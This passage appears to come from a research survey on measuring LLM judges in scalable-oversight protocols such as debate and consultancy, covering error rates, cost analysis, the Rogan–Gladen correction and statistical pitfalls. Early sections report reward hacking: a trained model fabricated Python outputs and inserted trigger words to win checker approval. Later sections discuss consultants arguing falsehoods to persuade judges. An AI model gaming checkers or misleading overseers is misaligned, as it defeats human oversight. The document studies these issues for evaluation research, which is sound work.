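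In *Checking the Checkers*, wrong approvals did lasting damage. When the checker approved any answer containing "Certainly", OLMo mostly kept reasoning correctly and added the word at the start, but its accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the checker approved any answer containing "python", OLMo wrote imitation Python code and made up the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker.

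Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between collapse and plateau by how often a trigger appears at the start and whether answers containing it tend to be better or worse than average. A common trigger that goes with bad answers leads to collapse, while one that goes with good answers leads to a plateau. The plateau occurs because the judge eventually approves every answer, so the rewards no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

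Neither the FPR nor J at the start of training predicts this. One checker approved wrong answers that were close to the truth on either side, and another approved them on one side only. The one-sided checker approved fewer wrong answers and so started with a higher J, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo.

Language-model judges have weaknesses of this kind. *Checking the Checkers* describes a training run by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge rewarded them. In another study by Li and colleagues, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

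But wrong approvals sometimes do little harm, and wrong rejections can hurt training. The survey also covers an experiment in which incomplete unit tests approved bad programs. The training reward rose, but accuracy on held-out problems was unaffected, apparently because the model never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 38.5% of the answers a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected were correct. Correcting such rejections during training raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. If a judge rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't learn that subject.

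Elasky and colleagues are therefore right about the worst cases, but no single value of *r* describes training. The cost of a wrong approval depends mainly on whether the model can learn to produce more answers like it. The 11.7 additional wrong approvals in the Opus consultancy are a concern because a model could learn to write persuasive defenses.

Researchers also disagree about which metric to use when choosing a judge for training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that some recommend prioritizing precision, citing Plesner and colleagues, while others recommend maximizing J. But Plesner and colleagues warn that their experiment with unequal error rates can't isolate a general trade-off between precision and recall. Precision is also an awkward target because it changes as the model improves. The hypothetical judge's precision is 17% when one answer in ten is correct and 94% when nine in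 ten are, while its J stays at 0.4.

### Picking one answer from several

A developer can also use a judge to choose which answer to give a user. Suppose a model keeps generating answers to a question until the judge endorses one. The probability that the chosen answer is correct is the judge's precision on that question:

odds that the chosen answer is correct = prevalence odds × TPR / FPR

A wrong rejection now costs only the time and money needed to generate and judge another answer. This can make a very strict judge the best choice, as in this invented example where the model is right half the time:

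| Judge | TPR | FPR | J | Chosen answers correct | Answers generated per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 64% | 1.4 |
| Strict | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 88% | 2.5 |
| Very strict | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 91% | 9.1 |

The very strict judge rejects four in five correct answers and has by far the lowest J, but it makes the best choices. Using J to choose a judge for this task could therefore be a mistake if generating answers takes little compute.

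If the judge gives scores instead, the developer can generate a fixed number of answers and take the highest-scoring one. With enough answers, only the judge's highest scores matter. *Checking the Checkers* summarizes a mathematical analysis of this problem from *ROC-n-reroll*, by Dorner and colleagues (2025), which found that the ROC curve near an FPR of zero limits the accuracy that selection can reach, and that measurements with few attempts can't predict that limit.

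A judge with a high AUC can still choose badly from a large set of answers. Suppose a judge scores every correct answer above 99% of the incorrect ones, but gives the other 1% of incorrect answers its highest scores. Its AUC is 0.99. If half the answers are correct, the answer it scores highest out of 10 is correct about 95% of the time. With 100 answers this falls to 61%, and with 1,000 to less than 1%, because a set that large almost always contains at least one of the overrated incorrect answers.

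### How much truth pays

Another way to compare protocols is Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' agent score difference, which measures how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. In their experiments, they calculate it from Brier scores instead of logarithms to avoid infinite values.

With a judge that only says yes or no, suppose an agent scores 0 if the judge accepts its answer and −2 if the judge rejects it. Truthful agents then average −2 × (1 − TPR) and lying agents average −2 × (1 − FPR). The difference is 2 × (TPR − FPR), or twice Youden's J. Giving both error rates equal weight makes sense here, even if most answers are correct, because an agent's incentive to lie depends on how likely the judge is to accept each answer, not on the share of other answers that are correct.

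The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini as judge on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with stronger models arguing for the answers:

| Protocol | Agent score difference (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with questions, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate's lead over the judge alone is small. The poor result for consultancy is more striking, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that questioning the consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. But consultants were also told in their prompt that the truth of their arguments didn't matter and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. Agents in the one-argument protocol had the same prompt as debaters, which didn't include these instructions. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the questions from that of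 the prompt.

The measure also assumes that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves like one that chooses to deceive. Because it is an average, it can hide a rare but disastrous approval. The researchers suggest also studying the worst cases in future work.

### When the costs are disputed

People who disagree about *r* can still agree on how the results depend on it. Net benefit, which medical researchers use to evaluate diagnostic tests and prediction models, counts each right approval as 1 and subtracts *r* for each wrong one:

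net benefit per answer = prevalence × TPR − (1 − prevalence) × FPR × *r*

Rejecting everything has a net benefit of zero. For a given batch of answers, net benefit ranks judges exactly as expected cost does. Here are the results for Opus 4.5 per 100 answers:

| Policy | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 | *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse everything | 41 | 21 | −18 | −58 | −97 |
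| Openings-only consultancy | 32 | 24 | 8 | −8 | −24 |
| Full consultancy | 44 | 30 | 3 | −25 | −53 |
| Debate | 50 | 41 | 23 | 4 | −14 |

Readers can use the column that matches how bad they consider a wrong approval relative to a wrong rejection. If they have trouble naming a ratio, they can instead decide how confident they would need to be before accepting an answer. A reader who requires 75% confidence has an *r* of 0.75/0.25, or 3. At that ratio, debate is slightly better than rejecting everything, and both forms of consultancy are worse.

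The table still depends on the prevalence in this batch. A cost curve avoids that by combining prevalence and costs in one number, *w*:

*w* = prevalence / [prevalence + (1 − prevalence) × *r*]

Dividing the expected cost by the cost of getting every answer wrong gives *w* × FNR + (1 − *w*) × FPR. On a graph of this cost against *w*, each judge is a straight line from its FPR on the left to its FNR on the right, and the best judge at any *w* is the one with the lowest line there. The lines for Opus 4.5's two forms of consultancy cross at a *w* of about 0.49. Full consultancy has the lower expected cost to the right of that point, where correct answers are common or wrong approvals do relatively little harm. Debate has a lower expected cost than full consultancy at every *w*.

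## Do a judge's error rates stay the same when the base rate changes?

A cost curve uses a judge's TPR and FPR on one batch of answers to predict its costs at every other prevalence. The prediction is right only if the judge's error rates would be the same on the new answers. Many other calculations depend on this assumption, and changing the protocol is one of the easiest ways to violate it.

### The label-shift assumption

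Label shift is the standard condition under which error rates carry over. Let *x* stand for everything the judge reads: the problem, the answer and any arguments. Label shift holds between an old batch and a new one if:

P_old(*x* | correct) = P_new(*x* | correct)

P_old(*x* | incorrect) = P_new(*x* | incorrect)

A judge's TPR and FPR stay the same when only the proportions of correct and incorrect answers change, because its verdict depends only on *x*.

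Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, notes that the assumption suits cases where an item's class causes its features. A disease causes symptoms, for example, but an answer's correctness doesn't cause its text, because correctness is determined by the text and the question together. When the share of correct answers rises, the cause is usually something like easier questions or a better model, which can also change what the wrong answers look like.

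Some methods need less than full label shift:

- Correcting individual probabilities for a new prevalence requires each stated probability to reflect the same strength of evidence as before. Label shift guarantees this.
- Predicting a judge's accuracy, precision or expected cost at another prevalence requires only that its TPR and FPR stay the same.
- Ranking models by their endorsement rates, the use for which Collot and colleagues recommend Youden's J, requires the judge to have the same TPR and FPR on every model's answers.

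A researcher who has true labels for the batch of interest can calculate accuracy or balanced accuracy on it without any of these assumptions.

### How a protocol changes the wrong answers

Kenton and colleagues suspected that wrong answers come mostly from hard questions in open consultancy, but from easy and hard ones alike in assigned consultancy. An invented example shows how much this could change the judge's error rates. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are easy and 20 are hard. On easy questions, the judge endorses 95% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones; on hard questions, it endorses 80% and 60%. In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, it gets every easy question right and half of the hard ones.

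| Protocol | Correct answers | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 50% | 0.92 | 0.28 | 82% |
| Open consultancy | 90% | 0.93 | 0.60 | 67% |

The judge would treat any given answer the same way under both protocols, but its false positive rate more than doubles because the easy wrong answers are gone. This lowers its balanced accuracy by 15 points.

Arguments change *x* more directly, so error rates can differ even on identical answers, as they did when Opus 4.5 read the proposer's defense.

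### Evidence from medical tests

Medical researchers have much more data on this question. Textbooks often treat a test's sensitivity (TPR) and specificity (TNR) as fixed. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) checked this in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, using 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they compared studies where the disease was rarer with studies where it was more common.

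Sensitivity was higher and specificity lower where the disease was more common. In the highest quarter of prevalence, the odds of correctly identifying a sick patient were 1.47 times as high as in the lowest quarter, and the odds of correctly identifying a healthy one were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in the lowest quarter would have about 85% sensitivity and 65% specificity in the highest. Murad and colleagues also cite a smaller analysis of 23 meta-analyses, which found the same tendency for specificity but no consistent pattern for sensitivity. Some changes in that analysis reached 40 percentage points.

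The usual explanation for these changes is the spectrum effect, meaning that a test performs differently on mild and severe cases. Prevalence itself probably doesn't cause them. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* illustrates the effect with a model in which people have a disease if a continuous trait, such as blood sugar, is above a cut-off. If the whole population moves towards higher values, more people are sick, and the sick are on average further above the cut-off, so the test detects them more easily. The people who remain healthy are on average closer to the cut-off, so the test produces more false alarms.

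Something similar could happen with AI answers. A program that fails one hidden test in 50 is incorrect, but much closer to correct than one that doesn't run. As proposers improve, more programs pass, and the ones that fail may be harder to tell from the ones that pass. The judge's FPR would then rise with prevalence, as in the invented example. The medical data can't establish that AI judges follow this pattern, and Murad and colleagues list other possible causes, including errors in the reference labels. But the data do give a reason to check whether error rates stay constant, even for a test that doesn't involve reading arguments.

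### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the error rates do carry over, researchers can work out how many answers are correct without labelling the new batch. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the identity for the endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = FPR + prevalence × (TPR − FPR)

Subtracting the FPR from both sides and dividing by TPR − FPR gives:

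prevalence = (endorsement rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Since FPR is 1 − TNR, this is the same as:

prevalence = (endorsement rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. The formula fails if J is zero, because the endorsement rate then contains no information about prevalence.

Lee and colleagues proposed this correction for AI judges in November 2025. It removes the bias of their example judge, whose raw scores were too high for models below 75% accuracy and too low for models above it. That judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, so an endorsement rate of 60% gives a corrected estimate of (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%, and an endorsement rate of 84% gives 90%.

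The main advantage of this correction over others is that it works even when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled and new answers. Suppose half of the labelled answers are correct, but 80% of the new ones are. Lee and colleagues' judge would then endorse 78% of the new answers. The table shows the results for this case from the estimators they compare.

| Estimator | What it assumes is the same in both batches | Estimate (truth: 80%) |
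|---|---|---|
| Share correct among the labelled answers | Prevalence | 50% |
| New endorsement rate, adjusted by the judge's average error | Labelled prevalence minus labelled endorsement rate | 68% |
| Share correct after each verdict, applied to the new verdicts | Precision, and the share of rejected answers that are correct | 61% |
| Rogan–Gladen | TPR and TNR | 80% |

The adjustment in the second row is the basic form of prediction-powered inference (PPI), a popular way to combine a few human labels with many machine labels. In this example it does worse than the uncorrected 78%.

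When the labelled answers are a random sample of the batch, the ranking changes. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI then has smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. For Lee and colleagues' judge, with 1,000 verdicts, 200 labels and half the answers correct, the 95% interval is about ±10 points for Rogan–Gladen, ±7 for basic PPI and ±6 for a version of PPI that tunes how much weight the verdicts get. Averaging the 200 labels alone gives ±7, so in this case Rogan–Gladen is less precise than not using the judge.

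Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction beats human labels alone. J has to be above about 0.71 if the judge has equal TPR and TNR, half the answers are correct, and the judge can label an unlimited number of them. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of chatbot responses, met the general version of this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 was close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

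For most of these judges, the correction saves work only if researchers can reuse labels across many batches. Reusing them requires assuming that error rates stay constant, because otherwise each batch needs its own labels.

### When the assumed error rates are wrong

Suppose 60% of a batch is correct and the judge's TPR is 0.8. A team's older data gave a TNR of 0.5, but on this batch the TNR is only 0.4. The judge endorses 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 72% of the answers, and the team calculates:

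(0.72 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73

The raw score was 12 points too high, and the corrected one is 13 points too high. Fiedler derives a formula for this error:

error = [prevalence × change in TPR − (1 − prevalence) × change in TNR] / assumed J

The ten-point drop in TNR affects only the 40% of answers that are incorrect, so it adds four points to the endorsement rate. Dividing by a J of 0.3 turns these four points into an error of 13 points. With an assumed J of 0.8, the error would have been five points.

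A change in leniency is especially harmful because its two effects in the formula add up. A more lenient judge has a higher TPR and a lower TNR, and both changes raise the estimate. If the judge instead gets better at recognising both kinds of answer, TPR and TNR both rise, and their effects on the estimate partly cancel.

In an extreme case from Elasky and colleagues, Opus 4.5 had a TPR of 0.65 and an FPR of 0.40 as a judge when it read only the answers. When it also read the proposer's defense, it endorsed 102 of 119 answers, or 86%. Correcting this figure with the earlier error rates would imply that 182% of the answers were correct. The true figure was 60.5% in both formats.

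An impossible estimate is easy to recognize as a mistake, but the same procedure gives a believable wrong estimate for the larger Qwen pairing on code. Debate made that judge stricter, so correcting its debate verdicts with the error rates from openings-only consultancy gives an estimate that about 48% of the programs were correct, when 73.7% were. A team could easily conclude that debate had produced much worse programs.

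### One judge, two models

A judge's error rates can also differ between two models under the same protocol. Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. The judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

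Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' error rates and the rest to compare the models. For the shared correction, Fiedler applied the error rates measured on Qwen's answers to both models, to imitate a team that has labels for its current model but not for a new one.

On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.382 on Qwen's answers but 0.094 on Gemma's, and the interval for the second figure included zero. Gemma's true accuracy was higher, at 76.6% against Qwen's 71.8%. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points.

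| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts already had the wrong sign before the shared correction, which Fiedler describes as a sign reversal. When the correction uses the same error rates for both models, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. As long as J is positive, the correction can't change which model is ahead and can only make the gap look larger. In this case, it turned a false deficit of 13 points into one of 33.

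Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but J was near zero, so the interval was too wide to be useful. Tuned PPI identified the right winner but overestimated its lead.

The prevalences differed by only five points, so the base rate can't explain much of the gap in J. Most of the gap came from correct answers. Mistral Large endorsed 98.8% of Qwen's and only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, while its TNR was low for both models. The judge also had a lower TPR on the model with more correct answers, which is the reverse of the medical pattern. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, endorsed the same 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers. This suggests that the cause lies in the answers themselves. Perhaps they contained little reasoning once the final letter was removed, though Fiedler doesn't report checking this.

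The results on the mathematics questions were less dramatic but perhaps more worrying. The two models were practically tied, with Gemma truly ahead by 0.3 points. Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference between these values included zero. A team might have concluded that it could use the same error rates for both models. Correcting with shared error rates, however, put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded a tie.

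### The case for the correction

The best evidence for Rogan–Gladen comes from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which recommends a different method, continuous calibration. This method uses labelled examples to estimate the true outcome to expect at each value of the judge's score. Landesberg and Narayan compared the two methods on 9,999 pairs of chatbot responses for which people had voted on the better one.

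In the test set, response A won about 51% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan varied A's share of wins in the labelled set from 30% to 70%. Continuous calibration was off by −0.14 at one end of that range and +0.14 at the other, because it carried the labelled set's base rate into its estimates. Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.007 throughout. When the labelled and test sets had the same balance, continuous calibration was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen.

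This result is consistent with Fiedler's. Changing the proportions of two classes within one pool doesn't change the examples in each class, so label shift holds by design. The experiment shows that Rogan–Gladen works when label shift holds, as the method assumes. Fiedler's biology questions show the effect of violating that assumption. Moving from assigned to open consultancy, or from consultancy to debate, is more like Fiedler's case because it changes the answers, the evidence or both.

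### What to measure again

| What changed | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| Only the proportions of correct and incorrect answers from the same pool | Prevalence, which Rogan–Gladen can estimate |
| The protocol or the judge's instructions, with the same answers | TPR and TNR |
| The model that writes the answers, or who chooses which answer to defend | Prevalence, TPR and TNR |
| The proposer, through training on the judge's verdicts | All three, repeatedly during training |

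A team can lower the cost of the second row by reusing labels. An answer's true label is the same under every protocol, so a team that has labelled a set of answers once can run the judge on it under each protocol and pay for more labels only when it adds new answers.

The judge's instructions belong in the table because their effect depends on the protocol. When Elasky and colleagues removed the clauses telling the Qwen3.5-35B judge to be skeptical, its macro-F1 rose by more than eight points in both kinds of consultancy and by at most 1.4 points in the two debate formats. The same change barely affected a larger, 122-billion-parameter judge. Error rates from one combination of judge, protocol and instructions may therefore be useless for another.

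Landesberg and Narayan recommend an audit with 50 to 200 fresh labels before reusing old labels for a new model. The audit checks whether the calibrated scores are right on average for the new model's answers. In their experiment, which used GPT-5's ratings as the truth, a calibration fitted to one model setup passed the audit for three others. It failed for a setup that gave deliberately unhelpful answers, overestimating their quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

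An audit of that size catches large failures but can miss smaller ones that still matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in TNR from 0.5 to 0.4 between two separate samples, a team needs almost 400 incorrect answers in each. If three quarters of the answers are correct, the team must label about 1,500 per sample. As a partial remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting the result for each group and then combining them. In the invented consultancy example, separate rates for easy and hard questions would recover the true 90%, whereas the pooled rates from assigned consultancy would give 97%. The remedy works only if the team knows which features affect the judge and has enough labels in each group.

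## What else can make one protocol look better than another?

A researcher can know a judge's error rates under consultancy and debate without knowing why they differ. A badly worded prompt, a faulty answer key or a small sample can produce a gap on every metric. For example, about half of debate's 14-point gain in macro-F1 for the Qwen3.5-35B judge on code depended on the judge's instructions.

### The judge's prompt

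Elasky and colleagues originally gave this judge four special instructions: trace the program through an example, treat the proposer's defense as biased, name a concrete failing input before calling the program wrong, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. They began to doubt this prompt when they read debates in which the judge overruled both debaters and rejected a program, often by inventing a counterexample. In one case it objected that a correct program would overwrite the last item of a list, although the line above ruled that out.

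They removed the four instructions and reran only the judge on the saved transcripts. They also tried both prompts with a larger judge, Qwen3.5-122B. The table gives macro-F1.

| What the judge saw | 35B judge, original prompt | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge, original prompt | 122B judge, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings-only consultancy | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
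| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Openings-only debate | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| Debate's lead over consultancy | 14.0 points | 7.3 points | 3.3 points | 1.9 points |

The debate scores barely changed, so nearly all the variation in debate's lead came from the consultancy baseline. The simpler prompt removed a handicap that had mainly affected consultancy, so the original 14-point lead overstated what a critic adds. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more robust estimate.

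The larger judge was the same model as the critic, so the critic could add less. With this judge and the simpler prompt, the 95% interval for debate's lead ran from −0.5 to 4.4 points. This limits where debate is useful, but it isn't evidence against the gain for weaker judges.

In their first post about these results, Elasky and colleagues wrote that the skeptical prompt had caused many more wrong rejections without a matching drop in wrong approvals. Their published error shares suggest that this isn't the full explanation. Under the original prompt, the consultancy judge wrongly rejected only 3.5 of every 100 programs and wrongly approved 16.0. Eliminating every wrong rejection would have raised its macro-F1 to about 0.73, so it must also have approved fewer wrong programs to reach 0.774. The original prompt may have been less skeptical than it looked, since two of its four instructions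 (the demand for a failing input and the advice to lean towards "correct") favor the proposer.

The simpler prompt made the gpt-oss-20B judge worse, lowering its macro-F1 in all four formats by 2.4 to 6.9 points. In debate, the share of its verdicts that the software could read fell from over 99% to 87%, apparently because the deleted instructions had also helped this judge format its replies.

How researchers count unreadable verdicts can create a difference between protocols. Suppose 13% of verdicts are unreadable, regardless of whether the answer is correct, and the software counts them all as rejections. TPR, FPR and Youden's J then all shrink by 13%. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 81% would appear to have 77%. Counting unreadable verdicts as endorsements would lower J by the same amount.

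*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* describes a debate experiment in which two judges discussed the same pair of answers for up to three rounds. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 points between the first verdict and the last. But the software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first verdict, and the researchers hadn't saved the raw replies. The largest gains came from pairing a very small judge with a much stronger one, and some of the improvement may have come from the small judge later producing a readable verdict.

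Even small changes to a prompt's wording can change a judge's verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two prompts with the same meaning led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a new prompt moved about 30% of scores by one point, but the scores' agreement with human ratings stayed largely stable. Changes to individual verdicts can cancel out in an average, though for the Qwen3.5-35B consultancy judge they clearly didn't.

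A judge can also change its verdict when it reads the same prompt twice. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) uses more than a million judgments to separate this noise from the effect of prompt wording. Lowering the sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, made a Qwen judge's repeated verdicts more consistent but increased its estimated sensitivity to wording almost fivefold. Consistent verdicts under one prompt are therefore not evidence that another prompt would give the same result.

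### The judge's strength

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to several models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (p = 0.07), and three other proprietary models showed no clear change. They then repeated the test with a system prompt that gave each judge a true or false belief about the general topic. GPT-5.2's gain almost disappeared, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7 and 10 points. A study with only one judge and one prompt could have found that debate helps, hurts or does nothing, depending on which judge and prompt it used.

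The judge's strength can also reverse the ranking of two protocols. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a protocol in which two models that disagree look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the new protocol beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with two groups of stronger judges. Each dataset had only 88 to 153 questions for this pair of experts, so the reversal could be due to chance.

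Across all conditions with weak judges, accuracy was 62.1% under the new protocol and 49.2% under debate. We can learn little about the judge from this comparison. Under the new protocol, the two experts ended up agreeing on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy was almost the same as that of the agreed answers.

The debate baseline was also very weak. Jiang and colleagues used only questions that exactly one of the two experts initially got right, so picking an expert at random would have matched debate's accuracy. Always picking the stronger expert would have been right 64.6% of the time, more often than either protocol.

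### Wrong reference labels

In February 2026, three months before the positive results, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate mostly made judges worse. They paired GPT-5-mini debaters with a GPT-5-nano judge, and Qwen3-8B debaters with a Qwen3-4B judge, on Python problems from BigCodeBench+ and puzzles from ARC-AGI. The judge ruled either on one solution that a critic had reviewed or on two solutions from separate proposers. For each speech, debaters either made a single attempt or submitted the highest-scoring of four.

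This gave 16 comparisons between debate and consultancy. Debate did worse in 11, tied in four and did better in one. In that one, the GPT-5 judge judged single puzzle solutions after the best of four speeches.

The worst result came from the GPT-5 pair on Python problems with two proposers. The judge's false positive rate was 30% when it saw only the answers, 39% in consultancy and 90% in debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time in consultancy and 11% in debate. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave when it saw only the answers, and about three quarters of those changes were for the worse. Elasky and Nakasako blamed credulous judges, who watched two confident debaters answer each other and concluded that one must be right.

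In their May paper, Elasky and colleagues instead blame faulty tests and specifications. They had language models review all 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, and the models flagged 646. One task was to generate a series of values over a range of dates, including both end dates. The range 1 to 10 January should give ten values, but the test checked for nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge endorsed both, so the faulty test made two reasonable endorsements count as false positives.

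Faulty labels probably contributed, but they are unlikely to explain the whole jump to 90%. The labels were the same when the judge saw only the answers, yet it endorsed just 30% of the programs labelled incorrect. Suppose a third of the "incorrect" programs were really correct. Even if the judge endorsed all of these after the debate, it would have had to endorse 85% of the truly incorrect programs to reach 90%. Label errors could explain much more of the jump only if the judge rejected most of the mislabelled programs at first and endorsed them after hearing the debate.

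Two other facts suggest that labels aren't the full explanation. According to the February post, the experiment used an already cleaned version of the benchmark, though the May paper refers to the original. Debate also trailed consultancy on ARC-AGI. With the GPT-5 pair, the judge of single solutions was right 72.6% of the time in debate and 78.0% of the time in consultancy without speech selection. Ambiguous Python specifications can't explain that result, because a puzzle solution is correct only if it matches the target grid.

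Much else changed before the positive result:

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two pairings, with GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B as judges | Five pairings, most with stronger judges |
| Tasks | BigCodeBench+ and ARC-AGI | CodeContests+ and ARC-AGI-2 |
| Solutions per verdict | One or two | One |
| Main metric | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |

The new metric can't explain debate's improvement, because debate also raised accuracy in the pairings where it raised macro-F1. Dropping the two-proposer format can explain only part of the improvement, because five of debate's 11 significant losses came from comparisons with one solution. The other six came from the eight two-proposer comparisons.

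The judge's strength is a more plausible explanation. Qwen3-4B was a judge in both studies, and debate didn't help it in May either. But the debaters and tasks also changed, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

Elasky and colleagues say they abandoned several other datasets, some because the labels were wrong and some because their models already solved nearly every problem. These are good reasons, but a team should still choose its datasets before it sees which protocol wins on them. Otherwise it can favor one protocol without meaning to.

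### Small classes and paired tests

The puzzle experiments in May had about 120 tasks, and the proposers got about 45 of them wrong. A false positive rate near 50% measured on about 45 wrong answers has a 95% confidence interval of roughly plus or minus 14 points. Halving this margin would require four times as many wrong answers, or about 480 equally hard puzzles.

Testing both protocols on the same answers reduces the uncertainty in the difference between them. Opus 4.5 endorsed 33 of 47 wrong answers in consultancy and 22 in debate, a drop of 23 percentage points. If the two counts had come from separate sets of 47 answers, the margin of error on that drop would be about 19 points. With the same 47 answers in both protocols, the margin is about 12 points if the judge withdrew 11 endorsements and added none, because only changed verdicts contribute to it.

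Carro et al. and Elasky and Nakasako both use McNemar's test, which applies this idea to accuracy. The test counts only the answers that the judge got right under one protocol and wrong under the other, and checks whether they split between the protocols more unevenly than coin tosses would. When Opus 4.5 read the proposer's defense, 25 of its verdicts changed from wrong to right and 17 from right to wrong. Coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 28% of the time.

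Macro-F1 isn't an average over individual answers, so McNemar's test doesn't apply to it. Elasky and colleagues used a paired bootstrap for their macro-F1 intervals, which gets the same benefit by keeping both protocols' verdicts on each task together during resampling. A sample with many easy tasks then affects both protocols. The interval is the middle 95% of the resampled differences.

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. The two code pairings where debate made no detectable difference had standard errors of about 1.2 and 1.7 points, which is why their detection limits are 3 to 5 points. The published intervals for the puzzles imply standard errors of 4 to 5 points, so those experiments could reliably detect only gains of at least 12 to 14 points. Debate's measured gains were 14.0 and 15.7 points. Experiments that can detect only large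 effects tend to overestimate the effects they find, so the true gains on puzzles may well be smaller.

Running more tests also makes it more likely that one protocol will look better by chance. Elasky and colleagues report about 30 comparisons, but they applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests rises, to only the five main ones. Debate's three gains remained significant after that correction. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, only two of 18 comparisons between successive judge models remained significant after the same correction.

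### A procedure for comparing protocols

1. **Use the same answers.** Generate the answers once and show them to the judge under every protocol. If a protocol must produce its own answers, report how many are correct separately from how well the judge did.
2. **Check the labels first.** Ask people to recheck a random sample without telling them the judge's verdicts or the protocol. Rechecking only the verdicts that hurt a favored protocol would bias the result.
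3. **Tune the baseline as carefully as the new protocol.** Allow the same number of prompt revisions for each, on problems that won't be in the test, and give the baseline comparable computing power. Elasky and colleagues tried adding a second independent consultant on code. It made no detectable difference in the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points in the smaller one, so extra advocacy alone doesn't reproduce debate's gain.
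4. **Publish all four counts for every protocol.** Readers can calculate any metric from the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Add the number of unreadable verdicts and the rule for counting them.
5. **Reweight the results to a common prevalence.** Combine each protocol's TPR and TNR using the same share of correct answers. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, debate raises accuracy from about 67% to 81% if half the answers are correct, but only from 89% to 92% if nine in ten are. These figures assume that the error rates carry over to the new mix.
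6. **Put an interval on the difference.** Separate intervals for consultancy and debate can overlap even when the difference between them is clear, because each includes variation in task difficulty that a paired comparison removes.
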